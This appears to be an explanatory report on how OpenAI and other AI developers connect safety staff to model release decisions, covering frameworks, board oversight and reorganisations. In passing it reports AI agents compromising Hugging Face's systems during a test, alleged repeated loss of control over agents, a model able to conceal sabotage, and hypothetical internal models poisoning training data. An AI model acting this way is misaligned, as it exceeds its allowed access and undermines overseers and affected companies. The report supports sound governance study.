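# Separating safety teams from release decisions at AI developers

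## What does it mean to separate safety staff from release decisions?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff to find out whether a new model is dangerous, build safeguards into it, or advise on whether it is safe to release. The release decision is the decision to make a model available to the public, selected customers or the developer's own employees. Whoever makes that decision faces production pressure, which is the influence of deadlines, costs and competition on decisions about safety.

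AI developers sometimes reorganise by merging a safety team into a product group, moving it under a different executive, or dissolving it and reassigning its members. Such a move may change how much influence safety staff have over releases, or it may change only their job titles. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which from the announcement alone. It helps to know how the developer makes release decisions, who contributes to them, and through what channels.

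### From training to release

A developer trains a large model first on a huge body of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Safety testing can start during training. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fair guide to the general sequence, though the details differ at other companies.

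At OpenAI, evaluators start with automated tests, each with a preset score that would indicate a dangerous level of ability. They run the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company still treats the results as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities. If the automated scores are inconclusive, it can order a "deep dive", in which experts attack the model by hand or an outside group runs a laboratory study.

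The results go into a report on the model's capabilities. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development. A second report lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. The harm might come from a malicious user or from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions.

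Deciding whether to release a model takes judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking ability. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Filters and monitoring add protection beyond those refusals, so the other 8.5% doesn't measure how many attacks on the product would succeed. Someone still has to judge whether these safeguards together are good enough, and OpenAI's standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Two competent people could read the same reports and disagree, so it matters who takes part in the decision and whom they answer to.

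At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then make the final go or no-go decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment decisions as settling whether, how and under what conditions a developer releases a system, and the options include gradual or restricted release. If the risk is still unacceptable after new safeguards, the developer can add more, halt, or recall a model already on the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers within days, while a small group of trusted testers would have the strongest hacking abilities. Safety staff may therefore shape the terms of a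 launch without stopping it, and counting only blocked launches will miss that influence.

### Release inside the company

A developer's employees usually get a new model before anyone else does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, and they expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly permanently. Employees use such models to write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code, or poison the training data of its successors.

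That scenario is still hypothetical, but harm before release has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. There was no launch meeting at which anyone could have objected. OpenAI says it then paused some of its training for two weeks to harden its training environment.

Outsiders know little about how companies make this earlier decision. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and a year later Ziosi and colleagues still found far less public information about internal decisions than about external ones. Laws and company policies have since begun to address internal use, at least on paper. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly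 summaries. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet such laws, the company can approve a model for internal use once the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. A safety team could still attend every public launch meeting and have no part in the decision, perhaps months earlier, to let the company's own engineers use the model.

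### Who the safety staff are

Safety work falls into five kinds, some more closely tied to a release than others. Dangerous-capability evaluators are the closest. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hardened network, and a launch review starts from their findings. Safeguards staff train the model to refuse, build the filters around it and watch for abuse after release. Their evidence goes into the second report, which puts them in the slightly awkward position of vouching for their own work.

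Security staff protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) from theft and keep the systems that train and run it isolated from the outside. OpenAI requires adequate security before it develops a High model, so a security chief can affect a release without attending the launch meeting.

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend. Some examine the model about to be released, while others work on problems that will arise only with systems several generations away and have no part in the current launch. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document on testing that accompanies the model's release, describes how near-term findings were used in a release decision. Staff saw increases in some misaligned behaviour, including an ability to conceal sabotage, and concluded that none of it was serious enough to affect the deployment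 assessment. That judgement may well have been right, but outsiders can see only that the findings were considered, not how hard anyone argued over them.

Policy and ethics staff write the rules for what customers may do with a model and study harms short of mass casualties, such as bias or manipulation. They often have the weakest formal connection to launches because safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophe. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers that trigger formal review and left it to usage policies and misuse investigations. No staff had to move teams, but the change could affect a persuasion specialist's role in launches as much as a reorganisation would.

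The effect on releases depends on what the team does. If a company dissolves a group that does long-range alignment research, its next launch may go ahead unchanged, and any harm would affect later models. Moving half a dozen evaluators could change the next launch.

### Two opposite meanings of "separation"

People who complain that a company has separated safety from its release decisions usually mean that the safety staff used to have a say in the discussion and no longer do. We call this "loss of say".

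In corporate governance, separation is more often a goal. Companies in many industries divide risk control into three lines: the managers who run the business, the risk and compliance staff who advise and check them, and the internal auditors who check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies this scheme to AI developers. The auditors keep a high degree of independence from management and report directly to the governing body, which in most companies is the board. Independence here means not answering to managers who are judged on launch dates or revenue. Auditors have no part in the launch itself, and this isn't seen as weakening the audit. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) warns that audit adds friction and that senior management can capture it, so a separate audit team may still not be independent.

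Separating safety staff from the managers responsible for launches is easily confused with separating them from release decisions, and a company could announce either change in the same words. In an invented example, a developer has ten evaluators in its model development group, under a vice-president who answers for launch dates. It moves them to a new risk department under the general counsel. In one version, the evaluators lose their access to models in training and their place in the weekly launch meeting, and their careful report arrives after the company has told customers the date. In another, they keep both, the vice-president no longer decides their pay, and their head gains the right to delay a launch until someone has dealt with her concern.

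Moving safety staff out of the teams that build or ship models will often have mixed effects. Evaluators may gain a manager with no launch to protect, but lose the hallway conversations in which engineers used to mention that something odd had happened overnight. Integration, which places safety staff inside those teams, keeps the conversations but puts evaluators back under a manager with a launch to protect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess the company's models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises, under protocols for disputes and conflicts of interest. The pilot is an attempt to combine independence with access, since the assessors work on site but OpenAI does not employ them. It is too new to show whether their findings change a release.

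### Five links between safety staff and a release

The hypothetical move had different effects depending on which connections between the evaluators and the launch it changed. Five of these connections are worth tracking: access to information, a seat where the decision is made, authority to delay the launch, a way to escalate concerns, and secure resources and jobs.

Access to information means that safety staff can test the model itself early enough for the results to affect the release decision, and that they hear about changes to it. Companies can most easily get the timing wrong without noticing. An evaluator who gets the final model three days before launch formally has access, but probably too late to influence the decision.

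Safety staff who attend the meeting where a release is decided usually have advisory power, meaning they can recommend for or against the release while someone else decides. They have less influence if they only send a document, because they aren't there to respond when an executive reads it optimistically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies on, among other things, whether they have designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk. It found that Amazon's framework includes reviews by several groups but doesn't clearly mention that role.

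Hold authority is the right to stop or delay a release until someone resolves a concern. The clearest recent example applies to activity inside a company rather than to a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, whereas under a purely advisory arrangement the launch date would stand while staff discussed the concern.

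An escalation route lets staff raise a concern with a higher decision-maker without going through the managers it is about. Under the Amazon policy, evaluators report a dangerous result to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Including the last two makes this something like an escalation route, since a report to the vice-president alone would be an ordinary report to the boss. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would let staff bypass the executives altogether.

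Secure resources and jobs are the least visible link between safety staff and release decisions. They depend largely on the reporting line, the chain of managers who control a team's budget, priorities and careers. Safety work can require a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as running the models it monitors. A manager who wants that capacity for a product can weaken a safety team without overruling it. Staff who expect a bad review for delaying a launch will sometimes not ask for the delay.

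The evaluators' move to the risk department looks like this when set against the five links:

| Link | If the move means loss of say | If the move brings independence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Evaluators see only the finished model | Evaluators keep access to models in training |
| Seat where the decision is made | They send a report | Their head attends the launch meeting |
| Hold authority | None, as before | Their head can delay a launch |
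| Escalation route | The general counsel decides what goes higher | Their head can go to the board |
| Secure resources and jobs | The launch vice-president still controls their computing budget | The vice-president controls neither budget nor pay |

A reorganisation should be judged by which rows of the table it changes. Whether the team survives or keeps its name is poor evidence, because a team can keep its name and office but lose every link in the table, and a company can dissolve a team but leave each former member with more influence than before. If the team is dissolved, someone should still be able to say who now has the authority to hold a release.

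The importance of each link also depends on a person's role. Researchers working on models that do not yet exist need a budget that lasts longer than a product cycle, but can do without a seat at launch meetings. Evaluators have roughly the opposite priorities, because a guaranteed salary is little use if the model arrives too late to test.

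## What say do companies' own rules give safety staff in a release?

OpenAI's safety staff can recommend against a release, but the chief executive can release the model anyway, and only the board can overrule him. OpenAI has published these rules in more detail than most of its competitors have. Anthropic's 2025 rules went beyond advice and gave one safety official a share in the decision. It is harder to tell whose objection would count at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

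### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from different departments, reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. It also decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework. That may be its most important power, since a model outside the framework doesn't need its review.

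The group can object to a release as planned and propose what would be acceptable, but it has no option to reject one outright. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is a sensible request from a company that releases models often, but it also puts some production pressure into the reviewers' instructions.

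OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a launch by leaving its review unfinished. Of the five links, its members have a seat where the decision is made but no hold authority.

The group's members also depend on the person they advise. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or his delegate, appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership also funds the safety work. A member who objected to three launches in a row could be denied reappointment. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but members may still keep the possibility in mind.

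One advantage of the arrangement is that a single identifiable person is responsible for each release and can't blame a committee. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. An executive who overrules the group should therefore leave a record that colleagues can see. That may make the executive more careful, but it doesn't stop the launch.

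An evaluator who thinks the group got it wrong has fewer options. Any employee can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible breach of the framework or a problem with how the company implements it, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating possible breaches. The framework's decision rules don't require anyone to delay the launch during an investigation.

The group's role in earlier decisions is less definite. In November 2026 OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. It is unclear from this wording whether the group sees every decision to give a model to OpenAI's own staff or only those someone chooses to send it.

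### The board committee above the chief executive

Altman's decision is final only within management. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, can review release decisions and demand information. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company beneath it. The restructuring turned that company into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control, and the committee sits on its board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had investigated the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to both so that they would not oppose it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records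 the agreement with California.

In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett describes a "pretty active role" for the committee, with the right to control safety procedures and halt model releases. That is hold authority, and the chief executive can't overrule the committee.

The other commitments concern the committee's independence. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the corporation's board. OpenAI had a year to arrange this. Mondaq, a legal news service, adds that the nonprofit alone appoints and removes the corporation's directors, and that the corporation must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign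 group that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. The most important, in its view, is that the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

These are unusually strong powers on paper, but the committee can halt a release only if it knows there is a problem, and it learns about most problems from the managers it oversees. It can demand reports, but the framework's decision rules give safety staff no right to address it without going through management. A head of evaluations who had failed to persuade Altman would need a director to ask about the problem.

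A director with technical expertise is more likely to ask that question. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

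By that standard, the appointment is weak evidence about releases. It adds a committee member who can read a safeguards report critically and has said publicly that he thinks the danger is close. But he is one of several members, and his appointment doesn't change the committee's powers. A release that the committee delayed against management's wishes would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not announced one. It has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but describes that as the company's own decision to take more time.

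Outside assessors might also notice what management misses, if they can talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the limits on the four organisations that OpenAI has brought in. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The present terms make the assessors a poor escalation route for a safety employee with a complaint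 about a launch, since the company learns of the contact before they can discuss the complaint.

### The 2026 framework and the promised rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

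The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

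It adds little about who decides on a release. Its section on responsibility makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for compliance with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for compliance with the European code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. For the release process itself, the section refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that makes Altman the decision-maker.

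OpenAI promised in August 2026 to replace that older framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version and considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November 2026. At the end of September, it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

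In the meantime OpenAI applied the old rules to a model they didn't fully cover. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for hacking under the existing framework and described the safeguards it thought necessary in the same post. Those safeguards may be good, but OpenAI set the standard and judged the model against it at about the same time, so safety staff who thought the standard too low had no earlier text to appeal to.

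### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The table uses the 2025 text of each competitor's policy, which may differ from the rules now in force because companies revise these policies often. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave a safety officer a role in release decisions. Under the May 2025 version, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for reducing catastrophic risk by making the policy work. The two decided together whether to release the model, and the officer's listed duties included approving training and deployment decisions. On a plain reading, the officer could withhold approval, which no one on OpenAI's advisory group can do.

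The two had to share their decision and the underlying report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release went ahead. The Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Both bodies could therefore see the evidence in time to object, although the release did not need approval from either. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's conduct went to the board.

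The officer's independence depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had the standing to say no to the chief executive, which a mid-level compliance manager might not have. But he also helped lead the research that produced the models, so he had an interest in seeing them released.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. This requirement is closer to an approval than to advice, but outsiders would need to know who sits on the body and whom they work for. At Meta, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk with reviewers from other disciplines. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more testing or required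 more safeguards. xAI planned to name "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers, but did not make clear who would make the final release decision.

| Company and text | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Where a disagreement goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (still in use) | Evaluators and safeguards staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; its safety committee can halt releases | Group's chair, then the chief executive; concerns policy for staff |
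| Anthropic, May 2025 (since rewritten) | Staff who write the two reports | The same staff, through the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two; the board | Officer; the board if it concerns the officer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | Unclear | Internal governance body | The same body | Unclear |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | The same reviewers | Leadership team | Leadership team | Unclear |
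| xAI, 2025 | Unclear | Risk owners, perhaps | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

"Unclear" in the table refers only to the published policy. xAI may well have a settled internal practice, but its safety staff couldn't publicly hold the company to it.

### How the companies scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, made a more systematic comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each score comes with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

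Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The part on governance, which bears most directly on safety staff, covers decision-making, advice and challenge to management, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The peer ceiling here was 75% and the median 20%, the widest gap of the four areas. Other industries have long had ways to organise this kind of oversight, so AI companies could copy them without waiting for the science of AI testing to mature.

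Scores for independence were low. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors. The researchers also found it unclear in most frameworks who makes the final decision or holds a veto. OpenAI reportedly scored 75% for its protocols on go/no-go decisions and 0% for having a risk committee at management level. If so, the two scores make some sense together, because OpenAI's rules are explicit about who decides, while the Safety Advisory Group's role is to advise.

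A high score shows that a company has put a commitment in writing. The researchers acknowledge that practice may differ from policy, that they scored whether commitments existed more than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with a frank but vague policy and a stubborn head of safety could be safer than its score suggests.

California alleges the opposite problem at OpenAI, that the company had good rules but didn't follow them. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead with testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. He also claims that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.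 No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. The alleged failures happened during testing, before any launch review, so even strict compliance with the release rules might not have prevented them.

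### What the rules require when a company moves its safety staff

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks requires a review before the company changes who does safety work or whom those staff report to, though both have procedures for changing the frameworks themselves. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department oversees updates, and OpenAI presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board and publishes the changes within 30 days.

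A reorganisation triggers these procedures only if it makes the text inaccurate. Abolishing the Safety Advisory Group would trigger them because the Preparedness Framework defines the group's duties, but moving the evaluators under a product executive would not, because the framework's decision rules don't mention whom they report to. OpenAI used to be more specific about the evaluators' place in the company. The first version of the framework set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the advisory group (OpenAI, 2023), and a February 2025 account of OpenAI's safety commitments still listed that team first among those working on safety (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, the revised rules on decision-making named the advisory group, its chair and "the safety organization leader", but no Preparedness team.

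The 2026 document names a Head of Preparedness as one of the people who may propose updates to it. OpenAI has promised to keep the document up to date, so it would have to correct the text if it abolished that post. But it could do so afterwards, and nobody would have to check whether the evaluators had lost access to models or a seat at the launch review. OpenAI's yearly assessment of the document covers changes in law, model capabilities, safeguards, incidents and industry practice, but not changes in OpenAI's own organisation.

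OpenAI's reasons for reopening its verdict on a particular model have the same gap. For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI updates its risk report if the basis for accepting the risk has materially weakened. Its examples are new capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents. Losing the team that monitors the safeguards could also weaken that basis, and a careful lawyer might read the clause to cover such a loss, but OpenAI doesn't mention it.

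The closest thing to an outside check is OpenAI's obligation to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Dissolving the Safety and Security Committee would surely qualify. On an ordinary reading, transferring thirty evaluators from one vice-president to another probably would not, even if it reduced their influence over launches.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar limit. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so management could not abolish the post of Responsible Scaling Officer on its own. But the policy's main protection for the teams who wrote the reports was the officer's duty to make sure they had enough resources.

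None of the six governance headings in the SaferAI study covers reviewing changes to the governance arrangements themselves. A company could earn full marks for its risk officer in December, reassign the officer's staff in January, and keep its score until someone read the next version of the policy.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, OpenAI's published rules did not require anyone to assess such a change beforehand.

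## What has OpenAI changed, and what is known of the effect?

OpenAI had been reorganizing its safety staff for more than two years before the dispute over the Preparedness team. It has confirmed most of the changes below, but it denies one, and another is known only from press reports.

| Date | Change | Where the work or authority went | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | End of the Superalignment team | Wider research teams | Confirmed |
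| October 2024 | End of the AGI Readiness team | Other teams | Confirmed |
| By April 2025 | One body takes over safety governance | Safety Advisory Group | Confirmed |
| February 2026 | End of the Mission Alignment team | Other teams | Confirmed |
| March 2026 | Altman gives up direct oversight of safety | Other executives | Reported |
| July 2026 | Safety teams join research | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | Confirmed |
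| July 2026 | End of the Preparedness team | Separate leads for each danger, under Saachi Jain | Disputed, though OpenAI confirms the separate leads |

### The teams of 2023

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams, divided roughly by how soon a danger might arrive. Safety Systems worked on models customers were already using. Preparedness assessed the most advanced models, and Superalignment looked for ways to control future systems far more intelligent than people.

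Preparedness was the safety team most directly connected with releases. Aleksander Madry founded it to test models for catastrophic risks before the public could use them, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team.

Despite the pledge, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark The Next Web recalled two years later in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that the company moved the remaining members into its broader research. Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee,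 which Altman led at first.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month. Employees later told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* reported that account alongside earlier complaints from staff. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Preparedness was a separate team with its own head at the time. If the employees are right, a dedicated team wasn't enough to get evaluators the time they needed.

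Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at most kinds of work), had also left by August 2024. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In October Miles Brundage resigned, and the AGI Readiness team he led closed. The company lost an internal critic, but its launch process probably didn't lose a step, because the team's role was to advise on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI.

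Preparedness survived but kept losing its leaders. OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning in mid-2024. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 and become what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation and put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", with Sandhini Agarwal as chair. The restructuring drew much less attention than the end of Superalignment, but it probably mattered more for releases because the advisory group judges whether a model has reached a danger threshold.

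### The first half of 2026

OpenAI seems to have left the post of head of Preparedness empty until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He held the post for about five months. Altman called him by far the best candidate and said the two would work together on changes across the whole company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. That public backing should have given Scandinaro more influence than his predecessors had.

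That same month OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so The Next Web overstates the resemblance when it calls the team Superalignment's successor. The closure is weak evidence about launches, since the team had no obvious part in testing models.

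The reported change in March could matter more. According to press reports, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety teams that month and left it to other executives. This is the least well documented change in the table. If the reports are right, Altman, who makes the final release decision under OpenAI's rules, stopped managing the people who supply the evidence for it. He would hear their concerns through another executive or through the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. He might then judge their work more impartially, but he would also have fewer chances to learn what was left out of their reports.

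In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), OpenAI employees said that Altman wasn't closely involved in security and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions. This later reporting supports the March reports only indirectly, because security is separate work from testing models.

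The same article gives the best available account of how OpenAI handled a warning before the July reorganisation. Two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no security protocols. The employees spoke anonymously and the executives' side is missing. Still, by the employees' account, the company put the schedule first even though the staff raising the concern had access to the information and could reach top executives.

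### The July merger

On 10 July 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that OpenAI had combined its safety and research teams under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. She reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint.

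Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that week that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024. His work included alignment and the Preparedness evaluations, so his exit affected the people whose findings go into a launch review. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under the old arrangement, became interim head and reported to Glaese. Wired reported that Heidecke resigned after the reorganisation but did not give his reasons.

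Chen gave two reasons for the merger. In the memo he wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement to Wired he said it was important for safety work to be part of developing frontier models, "with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He made that statement on the record, so the merger and its stated purpose are confirmed, but it doesn't establish whether safety staff got that role.

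The explanations are somewhat in tension. If evaluators see a model while it is still in training, they can raise problems while they are still easy to fix, and Chen's plan would then deliver what he promised. But in the memo he also took the shorter release cycle as given and asked how safety work could keep up with it, when he could have treated the pace itself as the problem. A safety team that joins research to keep up with a launch schedule will find it awkward to argue that the schedule is too fast.

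The Next Web counted the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Safety staff may therefore have been close to research already, in which case the change added a layer of management and a new boss. The public record doesn't establish that they moved from an independent department into research, which would be a much bigger change.

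The merger also didn't put safety staff under the executive who runs the products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cited a CNBC report that Brockman would keep control of the product teams, including ChatGPT, after applications chief Fidji Simo's departure. OpenAI's evaluators therefore report to the people who make the models, and someone else is responsible for selling them. That gives the evaluators some distance from revenue targets but little from people who want new models released.

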